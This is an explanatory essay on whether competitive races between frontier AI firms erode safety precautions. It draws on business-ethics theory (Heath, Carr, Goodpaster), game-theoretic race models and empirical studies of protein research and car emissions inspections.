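# Competitive races that erode AI safety and the moral limits of business rivalry

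## Why firms are allowed to harm their rivals

Frontier AI firms develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability and compete to be first with each new generation. Suppose one of them has finished training a model and could spend three more months testing it for dangerous behaviour. If it waits, a rival will probably release first and take the lead. Releasing now would keep the lead, but the public would get a model with any faults the extra tests would have caught. Firms facing this choice can push one another to take fewer precautions, meaning testing, security, safeguards or delays that lower the chance of harm but take time or money. A contest that has this effect is a safety-eroding race.

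One defence of the early release is that a firm in a competitive market is allowed to compete. Firms routinely do things to each other that would be wrong between neighbours or colleagues, and few people object. How much this defence justifies depends on why competition is acceptable, which business ethicists were debating long before anyone applied the question to AI.

A baker opens a shop across the street from an older bakery and sells better bread at the same price. Within a year, the older shop has lost its customers and closed, and its owner has lost her savings. The new baker foresaw this and went ahead. In most of life, a person who knowingly ruins someone else for private gain has done wrong and owes something for it, yet hardly anyone thinks the new baker owes the old one compensation. The old baker may have worked just as hard and been just as honest, so something other than what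 each baker deserves must make the harm acceptable.

### The market failures approach

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath explains why firms may harm their rivals by pointing to how competition benefits people outside it. On his account, much of everyday morality exists to prevent collective action problems, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Subway passengers who leave their newspapers behind each save a walk to the bin, but they all ride in dirty cars. A rule against littering prevents this. Competitive markets deliberately create the same kind of problem for sellers. Two sellers with unsold stock would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each can sell everything by charging slightly less than the other. The other then has to follow, and both end up with smaller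 profits. They would gladly agree to keep prices high, but antitrust law widely forbids this because their competition benefits other people. Buyers pay less, and prices come to reflect how scarce things are, which everyone in the economy relies on when deciding what to make and use.

Economists have a precise version of the claim that competition benefits society. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium reaches such an outcome if several conditions hold. No buyer or seller can have the power to set prices, everyone must know what they are buying, there must be a market for everything people care about, and trading must cost nothing. There must also be no externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a transaction that its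 price does not reflect.

To prove this, suppose that the market has settled and that some rearrangement of goods would leave one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new bundle of goods must cost more than she has to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, because anyone who could get something just as good for less would have had money left for something better. Let p be the prices, ω the goods the economy starts with, y what its firms produce (net of what they use up), and y′ what they would have to produce under the rearrangement. Together, the new bundles cost more than p·(ω + y), which is all that people have to spend. Firms maximise profit at these prices, so p·y ≥ p·y′. The new bundles therefore cost more than p·(ω + y′), the value of all the goods that would exist under the rearrangement,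 so the rearrangement is impossible.

The argument requires firms to maximise profit, since the step from y to y′ fails if they don't. It also assumes there are no externalities, because the proof measures how well off people are by the bundles they chose at a price. If someone breathes smoke from a factory, the smoke affects her life without being part of any purchase, and we can no longer tell from the sum whether she could be better off at no one's expense.

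Heath turned the theorem into an ethic for managers, the market failures approach, which he set out most fully in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Endörfer and Larue reconstruct the book's reasoning in a critical article, *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2022). The market's purpose is to produce efficient outcomes. When the theorem's conditions hold, firms produce such outcomes by pursuing profit, so they may pursue it and follow the looser moral standards that rivalry needs. When a condition does not hold, the market falls short of efficiency, which economists call a market failure. A firm that profits from the failure is then working against the efficiency that justified its permission to pursue profit. Endörfer and Larue sum up the resulting duties in a motto: do not exploit market failures. Heath based his approach on efficiency rather than equality or rights because he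 thought efficiency the least controversial. Redistribution takes from some to give to others, whereas a move towards efficiency can in principle leave everybody at least as well off.

The permission to compete is thus a limited moral licence to harm rivals by winning customers from them. Following the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, Heath treats the harm to the loser as a wrong when taken by itself, but one that is outweighed by the benefits of competition to everyone else. A competitor gets, at best, "a set of highly specific exemptions from particular moral obligations", and all other moral obligations still apply.

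Firms still have quite demanding duties when they compete. A review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists seven of Heath's rules for firms, which include minimising negative externalities, reducing the gap between what the firm and its customers know, not erecting barriers against new competitors and not opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections. The 2007 article has a more general set, modelled on good sportsmanship. Managers must respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter, even when the fine for breaking the law is smaller than the gain. They must not hunt for loopholes or start playing dirty because a rival has. Heath thinks these duties have to go beyond the law because some harmful strategies are too costly to police and others have not yet come to legislators' attention.

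Heath's most vivid case comes from Hungary in 1994, just after food production was privatised. Paprika makers ground up old paint, much of it lead-based, and mixed it into the spice to improve the colour. Honest producers had to copy the practice or lose their customers, and it spread so widely that officials ordered all paprika in the country off the shelves and destroyed it. The paprika makers were competing for customers, as the two bakers were, but they won theirs because buyers did not know about the lead. Costs pushed onto other people work in a similar way, and Heath lists "threats to safety" among them, alongside pollution and congestion. A firm that cuts corners can charge less than its product costs society, and its rivals then come under pressure to cut corners too.

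Critics doubt that the theorem can support any of these rules. No actual market meets its conditions, as Heath himself says, and economists have known since the 1950s that once one condition fails, meeting more of the others need not bring the outcome any closer to efficiency. Breaking up a monopoly that pollutes, for example, restores competition but usually increases output, and with it pollution. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, concludes that no substantive ethical guidance follows from Heath's approach. According to Endörfer and Larue, Heath answers that the perfect outcome hardly matters from day to day, because every voluntary exchange makes those who take part better off. They reply that if mutual benefit is enough, the ban on exploiting market failures loses its basis, because customers who pay a monopolist's inflated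 price also do so voluntarily and still prefer the product to the money.

Endörfer and Larue also point out how much a conscientious firm would have to know. The efficient amount of pollution in a river is often above zero, because people downstream may value cheaper goods more than perfectly clean water. To find that amount, the firm would need to know what each of them would accept in exchange for the pollution, and there is no market from which it could learn this. Testing an AI model raises the same difficulty, because the efficient amount of testing is less than the maximum possible and there is no market price from which to work it out.

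These objections seriously weaken the idea that managers can learn their duties from an economics textbook, but they matter much less in clear cases. A manager can know that lead in the paprika makes people worse off without a model of the Hungarian economy. Endörfer and Larue keep a version of the approach in which firms may make any mutually beneficial trade as long as they do not discriminate (on grounds of race or sex, for instance) and do not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. Under this version, managers must still foresee serious harm, which is hard enough, but they don't have to calculate an optimum.

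### Harm through prices and direct harm

Under this approach, the smoking factory is at fault and the baker who ruined her neighbour is not, because the two harms reach their victims in different ways. Neither victim had agreed to be harmed, and the bankrupt neighbour may well have suffered more.

Suppose a factory saves 100 dollars a day by running without a filter, and its smoke costs the laundry next door 300 dollars a day in soiled linen. If the laundry paid the factory 200 dollars a day to run the filter, each would be 100 dollars better off. The current arrangement is therefore inefficient, and it persists because nobody trades in clean air and the factory pays nothing for using it up. The baker's case allows no such improvement, at least if the market otherwise works as the theorem assumes. Customers would return to the old baker only if they gave up the better bread for nothing or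 someone paid them to give it up, and the new baker would lose the income. Other people's gains offset the old baker's loss. Her loss counts against the outcome if one cares about her in particular, or about how wealth is distributed, but it doesn't show that the market is inefficient.

Economists call harm through prices and lost business a pecuniary externality. The name is confusing because "externality" on its own usually means direct harm, such as smoke, and of the two, only direct harm reduces efficiency.

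Harm through prices may not be morally innocent. Endörfer and Larue imagine Ann, who grows red apples in a perfectly competitive market and has no savings. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves while Bob, who grows blue ones, prospers. The situation was efficient both before and after the change, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer the later one and cannot justify what happened to Ann. Heath can point to the second welfare theorem, which says that a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right assets. In principle, then, the state could rescue Ann by redistributing wealth and leave the market alone. Endörfer and Larue answer that Bob may then have to pay more in tax than he gained from the market, so starting from efficiency loses its original appeal, which was that everyone would win.

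The case seems to show that the permission to compete depends on some protection for the losers. This is less of a problem for the bakers in a country with unemployment benefits than for Ann, but it means that efficiency alone cannot justify the permission. Philosophers also debate market harms without reference to Heath. In *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, Endörfer argues that followers of John Stuart Mill, who held that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, cannot simply assume that market harms are exempt. *J.S. Mill and Market Harms* replies that Mill never exempted them, since he thought the state could legitimately intervene, although it generally did better not to. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* disagrees with Endörfer and treats such harms as a morally neutral part of how markets work until someone produces a better argument.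 All of this concerns whether firms are responsible for more than Heath allows, and none of these works suggests that they are less responsible for smoke.

### Business as a game, and business as ordinary life

Albert Carr took a much more permissive view in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing because bluffing is part of the game. He thought business also had its own game ethics because, as quoted in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, it has "the impersonal character of a game". Carr added that a business person who refuses to play this way will be at a serious disadvantage. Heath also compares business with games but draws nearly the opposite lesson, because he thinks a game is worth having only while its rules keep the players to strategies that benefit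 others. Carr would count deceiving a customer about a product as a fair bluff, while Heath groups it with the lead in the paprika as a strategy the rules should prevent.

The poker analogy is weak because poker players chose to play and know that the others will bluff. Applbaum, whom Heath cites on this point, observes that a used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to lie about the car's defects, but this does not give the dealer the right to lie. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, makes a related objection to Heath's own use of sport, arguing that harms people risk voluntarily are morally different from harms they risk involuntarily. Heath can answer part of this objection because he justifies the permission by its benefits to outsiders and does not need the loser's consent. Carr cannot give the same answer, because the rules of poker only permit players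 to bluff each other, not people outside the game.

The opposite view is that ordinary morality applies to firms unchanged. The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster described the conscience of a corporation as "a logical and moral extension of the consciences of its principals", the people on whose behalf its managers act. On this view, managers may not do anything for shareholders that it would be wrong for the shareholders to do themselves. Heath objects that this would rule out competition. A gas station owner who asked how he would like it if the station across the street cut its price would never cut his own, and drivers would keep paying more.

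That objection is less decisive than it looks, because ordinary morality already allows some rivalry. If two people apply for the same job, the one who gets it has not wronged the other. Endörfer and Larue mention a similar criticism of Heath, that the market is not special because love affairs and lawsuits are competitive too. A defender of Goodpaster can therefore accept the baker's victory without a separate ethic for business. Heath's and Goodpaster's views are also very close on direct harm to bystanders. Heath forbids it because it defeats the purpose of the market, and ordinary morality because people should not endanger others who have not agreed to the danger. Only Carr's view leaves the question open, because it does not cover people outside the game.

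### Who bears the risk from frontier AI

An under-tested AI model resembles one or another of these cases depending on who would suffer if it went wrong. If the danger fell only on customers, and they understood it, the price could in principle reflect it. Cautious buyers would pay more for a well-tested model, others would accept the risk for a discount, and a firm that tested too little would lose business for the same reason as a baker with stale bread. If customers did not understand the danger, the case would be closer to that of the paprika.

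The argument about racing AI firms assumes that part of the risk falls on people who neither sell nor buy frontier AI. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, for instance, harms patients who never paid for it. The model's price does not reflect what they stand to lose. The assumption can hold even if most of the risk falls on buyers and sellers, and it leaves open how large the risk is.

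## What makes a competition a safety-eroding race

Competition often makes products safer. For example, an airline with a record of crashes loses passengers to safer airlines. But competition erodes safety when four conditions hold. First, the winner gains much more than the runner-up. Second, precaution takes time or money that a firm could otherwise use to win. Third, much of the harm from skipping precautions falls on outsiders. Fourth, when a rival becomes less careful, a firm does best by becoming less careful too. This last condition separates racing from ordinary negligence, since a firm that would release an untested model even without competitors is careless but not racing.

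Frontier AI probably meets the condition about arriving first, though nobody knows how strongly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead can last. Users' prompts and corrections help a firm improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. A firm can also use its best model to write code for the next one, so a lead in capability can speed up its progress. Customers whose AI agents have learned their habits lose that benefit when they switch suppliers. Still, a firm that arrives a few months late can sell to many people.

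Precautions do not always put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that fierce competition should lead firms to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files, for example, will lose customers. But the article argues that frontier AI firms do too little research on rare catastrophes. Most customers would never notice whether a firm had checked if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a firm that spends weeks on the check gains little advantage in the market.

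### Other kinds of competition

Price competition has no finishing line, so a baker who loses customers this year can win them back next year with better bread. Even the Hungarian paprika makers, who put lead in their spice because their rivals did, were not racing, because nobody gained by being the first to sell paprika. An honest producer who survived until the authorities stepped in could carry on as before.

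In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get nothing. In Glenn Loury's model, from *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm commits a lump sum to research at the start, and a larger sum makes an early discovery more likely. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) instead let firms pay for research as they go, until one of them succeeds. With this change, an extra rival makes each firm spend more on research, whereas in Loury's model it makes each firm spend less. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe write in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that in much of the later literature, society loses because the laggards pay for research and win nothing. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that research in the early models creates no danger of a common disaster.

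An arms race between states can meet all four conditions. But states compete for security and power, so the benefits to customers that excuse a baker for ruining her neighbour can't justify their race. People often conflate races between states with races between firms when they talk about AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejecting a pause in September 2026 because "the Chinese won't pause". That argument is about rivalry between states, so an American firm that hurries mainly to beat another American firm needs a different one.

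In a regulatory race to the bottom, governments relax their rules to attract or keep businesses. This reduces legal protection for their citizens, whereas firms in a race give up their own precautions. A regulatory race can worsen a race between firms, since a government that fears losing its AI industry may decline to require the tests that firms are skipping.

### Players who hurt themselves and players who hurt the crowd

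A race can erode safety without harming any outsiders. Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Most professional players at the time did not wear helmets. One star blamed vanity, but many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective. "It's foolish not to wear a helmet," one player told *Newsweek*, but he went without "because the other guys don't". He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, shaken by the sight of Green, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he did not.

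As a made-up example, suppose a bareheaded player has an advantage worth 2 over helmeted opponents, who each lose 2 against bareheaded ones, and that the danger of injury takes 1 from a bareheaded player's payoff. If everyone wears a helmet, each player gets 0. A player who takes his off gets 1. Once everyone has done the same, the advantages cancel and each gets −1, but a player who puts his helmet back on gets −2. Schelling treats this as a many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If players went bareheaded only out of vanity, there would be no such dilemma. A rule might still help, though, because, as Schelling remarks, nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that his league requires.

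Suppose instead that a new kind of stick gives the same advantage of 2 by shooting the puck harder, but sometimes sends it into the crowd, so the danger falls on spectators. A player who alone has the new stick gains 2, and one who alone keeps the old stick loses 2. If everyone switches, the advantages cancel and the players get 0, the same as before. Each player is under twice as much pressure to switch as in the helmet case, where the risk of injury cancelled half of the advantage. Although hockey players as a group would vote for compulsory helmets, they have nothing to gain by banning the stick unless injuries start to keep people away from the games.

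Harm to outsiders therefore does not start the race, but it weakens the contestants' wish to be stopped, and it means that an agreement that suits all of them may still leave other people in danger. Frontier AI lies somewhere between the two cases, because a large enough disaster would also hurt the firms.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, the teams have good reason to fear a disaster but still take too little care. The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise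 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

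Take the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then faces the same choice, and the model looks for a level of safety from which none of them would gain by moving alone (a Nash equilibrium). Suppose that all have chosen s and that one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e to it, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s and left the team worse off by e than if its own had worked. The expected gain is thus ε·s·e/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

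s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this formula gives a number above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 4/5. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while five teams still run a risk of 3/5. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness matters less often, but the advantage it gets from cutting safety stays the same.

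Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk in these cases. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if each team knows its own capability but not the other's, because a weaker team takes more risk to make up for its low capability. The probability is also 2/3 if both teams know both capabilities. The stronger team then cuts safety just enough that the weaker team has no reason to undercut it, so its win is dangerous when its lead is narrow.

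Extra teams can lower the risk rather than raise it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the formulas give a risk of about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams.

Several of these results depend on the strong assumptions that only the winner can cause a disaster, that each team chooses its safety once, and that each added point of safety always lowers a team's score in the contest by a point. Armstrong and colleagues also leave the losses of outsiders out of the payoffs. Including them would not change what the teams do, since teams respond only to their own payoffs, but the outcome would count as worse for society. A team's behaviour does change if it escapes part of the damage. If a disaster leaves every team with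 a value of d instead of 0, the same calculation gives s = μ(1 − d)/(en). With μ = 1, enmity of 0.5 and d = 0.25, two teams that would take full precautions at d = 0 accept a one-in-four chance of disaster.

### How later models change the results

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* has a single round. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, each of which brings some income, and a large prize at the end. Developers who skip precautions avoid the cost and move s times as fast as careful ones (s now stands for speed), but they have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy strategies that have worked well for others.

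When the prize is near and far larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that a careless developer loses its winnings. If everyone skips precautions, everyone finishes s times sooner but keeps any winnings only with probability 1 − p. Developers are better off all being careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s. But carefulness spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer takes the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one, while a careful developer gets half at best. If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers end up in a careless race even though they would all prefer a careful one. Adding more teams widens this range, because a single careless team can beat all the careful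 ones.

Han and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold an "innovation zone", where skipping precautions is best for all developers. Their model can share a setback among the contestants, but it leaves out bystanders, so it is not evidence that carelessness is good for society. Their result for distant prizes is more useful. Developers then depend mainly on the income from each round, and careful behaviour usually spreads if setbacks or the detection of unsafe work are likely enough. A contest with the same firms and the same technology can therefore stop eroding safety if the prize becomes distant enough.

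Newer economic models mostly support the claim that more rivals mean more danger, though for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, like the hockey players who play without helmets.

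Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for hurrying: speeding up improves a lab's odds of winning, and the lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates for all the labs. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The best pace for the labs jointly would take 69 months and carry a 6 percent risk. If the prize no longer depended on speed but the labs still chose separately, the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, it would be 33 percent. The two reasons multiply each other, so a fast race needs both. The racing risk is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four.

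These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would move at the assumed speed. The model can show how the incentives combine, but it is no evidence that the contest between real labs is that strong. The effect of extra labs also depends on an assumption. In the main version, adding a lab does not change the total danger at a given speed. If each lab adds a danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

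The finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous has held up worst. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a military technology. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, they run less risk when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

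Knowledge helps more when rivals can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The model has two main patterns: racing, and pacing, in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Only racing can last if the risk is low, only pacing can last if it is high, and either can last in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide new models until release, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use knowledge only to see when undercutting will benefit them.

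In this model, whether firms race or pace themselves depends on the risk to their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about losses to society. By the same reasoning, firms that could stay in business after a disaster would have less reason to pace themselves, even if the disaster were just as bad for everyone else.

The condition about how firms respond to a careless rival is the least certain of the four. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states learn about a risky technology over time and can either use it at once or wait until they understand it better. A state that is hopelessly behind does not cut corners. One that is behind but still has a real chance is more dangerous if it badly wants to avoid losing, and it can push the leader to hurry too. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in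 an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simplified race were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

Making the technology safer can backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, both states always use the most powerful version they can when the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Slightly above that, there is an equilibrium in which the trailing state waits, and above about 20 percent the leader can wait too. A modest improvement in safety could therefore lead both states to stop waiting and so raise the total risk. Greater enmity never makes the race safer, which agrees with the earlier model.

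Choi and colleagues find a reason for firms to hold back when a rival rushes. They consider two firms that can each release a model immediately or test it first and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and because the two models are similar, the firm that waits learns something about its own. If testing is imprecise, a firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's release. If testing is more informative than watching the rival, a rival's early release makes a firm more eager to release early too, and both may rush out of fear of missing out. The argument for waiting assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model before it does further harm, which is more plausible for a faulty chatbot than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

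Restraint by one firm also has mixed effects on the others. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals become more likely to win. If the prize is very large, they then have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they slow down a little too. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly at this threshold, so a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed.

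## Evidence on whether competition reduces safety

Race models assume that precaution slows a contestant down, so they cannot show that real rivals abandon precaution. That would take evidence that work became faster, that people took less care, and that competition was the reason. All three are needed because a laboratory with a better machine may finish sooner and make fewer mistakes, and a firm with no rivals may become careless through its managers' complacency.

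Researchers have studied whether competition lowers standards in fields with plenty of data, including protein research, car inspections and air travel. None of the studies covers AI firms. The studies of protein research and car inspections find that competition lowers standards, and the researchers could rule out many other explanations. American flights, however, became safer even after the government let airlines compete freely.

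### Rushed proteins and lenient inspections

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this affects the quality of the work. A team can improve its results by spending longer on them, but each extra month gives a rival another chance to publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important proteins and do their worst work on them.

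They tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit solved structures. The archive scores each structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment could make out. The main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive, and about four-fifths came from ordinary university and company laboratories.

Because the archive does not record how important a protein looked to the scientists who chose it, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite the finished work, using only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of this estimate, with unpromising ones at the 10th. In ordinary laboratories, the promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a close race, in which a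 second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's came out, though only about one in ten promising proteins was in such a race. Teams finished the promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical promising structure was worse than roughly three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

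The loss of quality mattered to later users. Chemists designing a drug generally need a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of this. Other teams repeated many of the experiments and eventually made up most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Repair is also possible only when a mistake does limited harm before someone corrects it.

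In the market for car inspections, customers themselves often want less care. Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested, and a driver whose car pollutes would still like it to pass. The state licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to do the tests. It also fixes the price, so a station cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by being lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the following year. A regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

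Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks. Each additional neighbour was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after they controlled for the neighbourhood and for the car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this increase meant that, with one more neighbour, a station passed about one in every hundred cars that it should have failed. The first neighbour had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a station had five or six.

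New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had the most to fear, since 40 percent of them closed within their first year, and they could not use a low opening price to win customers from stations that drivers already knew. New stations with no competitors nearby were a little stricter than other stations. The new stations' stronger response to competition agrees with the experimental finding that people who fall behind in a race take more risks, although these stations had never been ahead.

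The inspection market resembles a safety-eroding race in that the driver and the station both benefit from a false pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the deal. It is not a race, because a station gains nothing by being the first to pass a car. But a station that refuses to cheat loses customers to one that will, like an honest paprika maker in Hungary. Unlike the paprika makers who had to hide the lead from their customers, the stations cheated in a way their customers wanted.

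### Whether competition was the cause

Hill and Stein tested whether the lower quality was due to important proteins being harder to solve, rather than to haste. When they adjusted for protein size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the estimated gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when they compared promising proteins with others solved by the same lead scientist, so it did not arise only because careless scientists choose fashionable topics.

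A better test comes from the structural genomics groups, which governments and other funders set up to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Scientists in these groups care less about being first, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If structures of promising proteins were worse only because those proteins were harder to map, these groups should have shown the same gap as other laboratories. Their structures of promising proteins were about 0.26 standard deviations worse than their structures of unpromising ones, compared with a gap of about 0.65 in ordinary laboratories by the same method. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the structural genomics groups may also feel some pressure to be first. Both kinds of laboratory did about equally good work on unpromising proteins, where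 there was little reason to race.

However, protein structures that had been the subject of a close race were hardly any worse than the rest. Hill and Stein explain that scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so a recorded race is a poor measure of the pressure they felt. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species. Teams race more often over human proteins, by about 3 percentage points, because of their medical uses, and the human structures were 0.2 standard deviations worse. The comparison works only if nothing except competition makes human structures worse. Human proteins were slightly simpler than the others by the available measures, which would tend to hide an effect of competition.

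Bennett and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because stations in crowded areas might differ from isolated ones in many ways. For example, mechanics with many neighbours could learn tricks from each other even if they were under no pressure to use them. Some stations, however, test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force, a university or an electricity company, so they have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these 442 fleet stations did not rise with the number of neighbours, which suggests that the other stations became lenient because they could lose business.

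A change in the testing rules shows how they did it. A car's computer runs several checks on its emissions system, and a mechanic can erase a recorded fault just before the inspection. Erasing it also resets the checks, which take a lot of driving to complete. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two checks incomplete, but cars from 2001 onwards could pass with only one incomplete, so the trick was much harder to use on newer cars. Each additional neighbour raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer cars. Mechanical differences between 2000 and 2001 cars can hardly explain this.

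The stricter rule made one method of cheating less useful, and the effect of competition on the newer cars almost disappeared, even though the rule did not reduce the number of stations or their wish to keep customers. Ordinary enforcement had not done the same for the older cars. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every station, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

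Neither study assigned competition at random, so an unknown difference between crowded and uncrowded markets could still account for some of the results. That difference would have to be unusual, though, because it would need to affect public stations but not fleet stations, and older cars but not newer ones.

### How large and how general the effect is

Scientists can work much faster without being much less careful, at least by their own account. Hill and Stein sent a survey to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete responses. Each biologist imagined having promising early results. A randomly chosen half read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and the rest read that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, a reduction of about a third. An index of the checks they planned to make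 before submitting the paper, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the computer code, was only 3.4 percent lower. The reduction was 5 to 10 percent for the most important checks, which were repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

The survey used random assignment, which the archive lacks, but it records only what people say they would do. Scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check, even anonymously, and nine in ten of those invited did not complete the survey. The quality scores in the archive, which scientists cannot exaggerate, suggest a bigger loss. Still, the survey gives reason not to treat speed as a measure of carelessness, because a team that fears a rival might speed up by working longer hours or putting its other projects aside.

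Both studies concern people who already compete for a living. Adam Smith and Karl Marx disagreed about whether competition makes people behave worse in general, and experiments have not settled the question. In one well-known study, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market, but later experiments with other designs cast doubt on the interpretation of this result.

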